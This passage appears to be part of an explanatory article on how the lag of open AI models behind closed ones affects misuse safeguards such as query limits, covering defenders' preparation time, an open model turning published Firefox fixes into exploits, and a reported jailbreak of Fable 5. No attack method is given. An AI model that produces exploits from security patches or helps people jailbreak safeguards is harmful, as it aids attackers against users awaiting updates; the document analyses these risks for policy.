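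The delay matters most if defenders use it. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In a hypothetical case where defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months, an eighth of the original number would still be exposed after a six-month delay. Defenders could achieve much less in six months against biological threats, where a new vaccine or better ventilation may take years.

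Even in computer security, preparation can backfire, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore benefit from the delay only if they also install fixes quickly.

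The gap between open and closed models may also persist. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, argues that closed models keep making new tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. If that continues, closed models will always have some abilities that open ones lack and that query limits could protect, though these abilities will change from year to year. Closed providers may also be able to slow open models' progress. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek appear in Anthropic's reports on the copying of its models. If copying contributes much to these companies' progress, restricting fraudulent accounts could lengthen the gap.

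The substitution argument can also lead both sides to relax their safeguards. Moonshot defended its release partly by saying that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Anthropic considered the June jailbreak of Fable 5 less serious partly because weaker models could demonstrate the same exploit. Each comparison is reasonable alone, but if every company counts only the risk it adds to what others already offer, the total risk can grow even though each addition looks small.

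A closed provider could test the strongest open models on each dangerous subject to decide where a strict query budget justifies the burden on honest users. It could keep strict limits where its own model is far ahead and relax them where an open model gives equally useful answers. Because open models lag closed ones by three to ten months, the provider would have to repeat the tests at least every few months, and promptly after each major open release.
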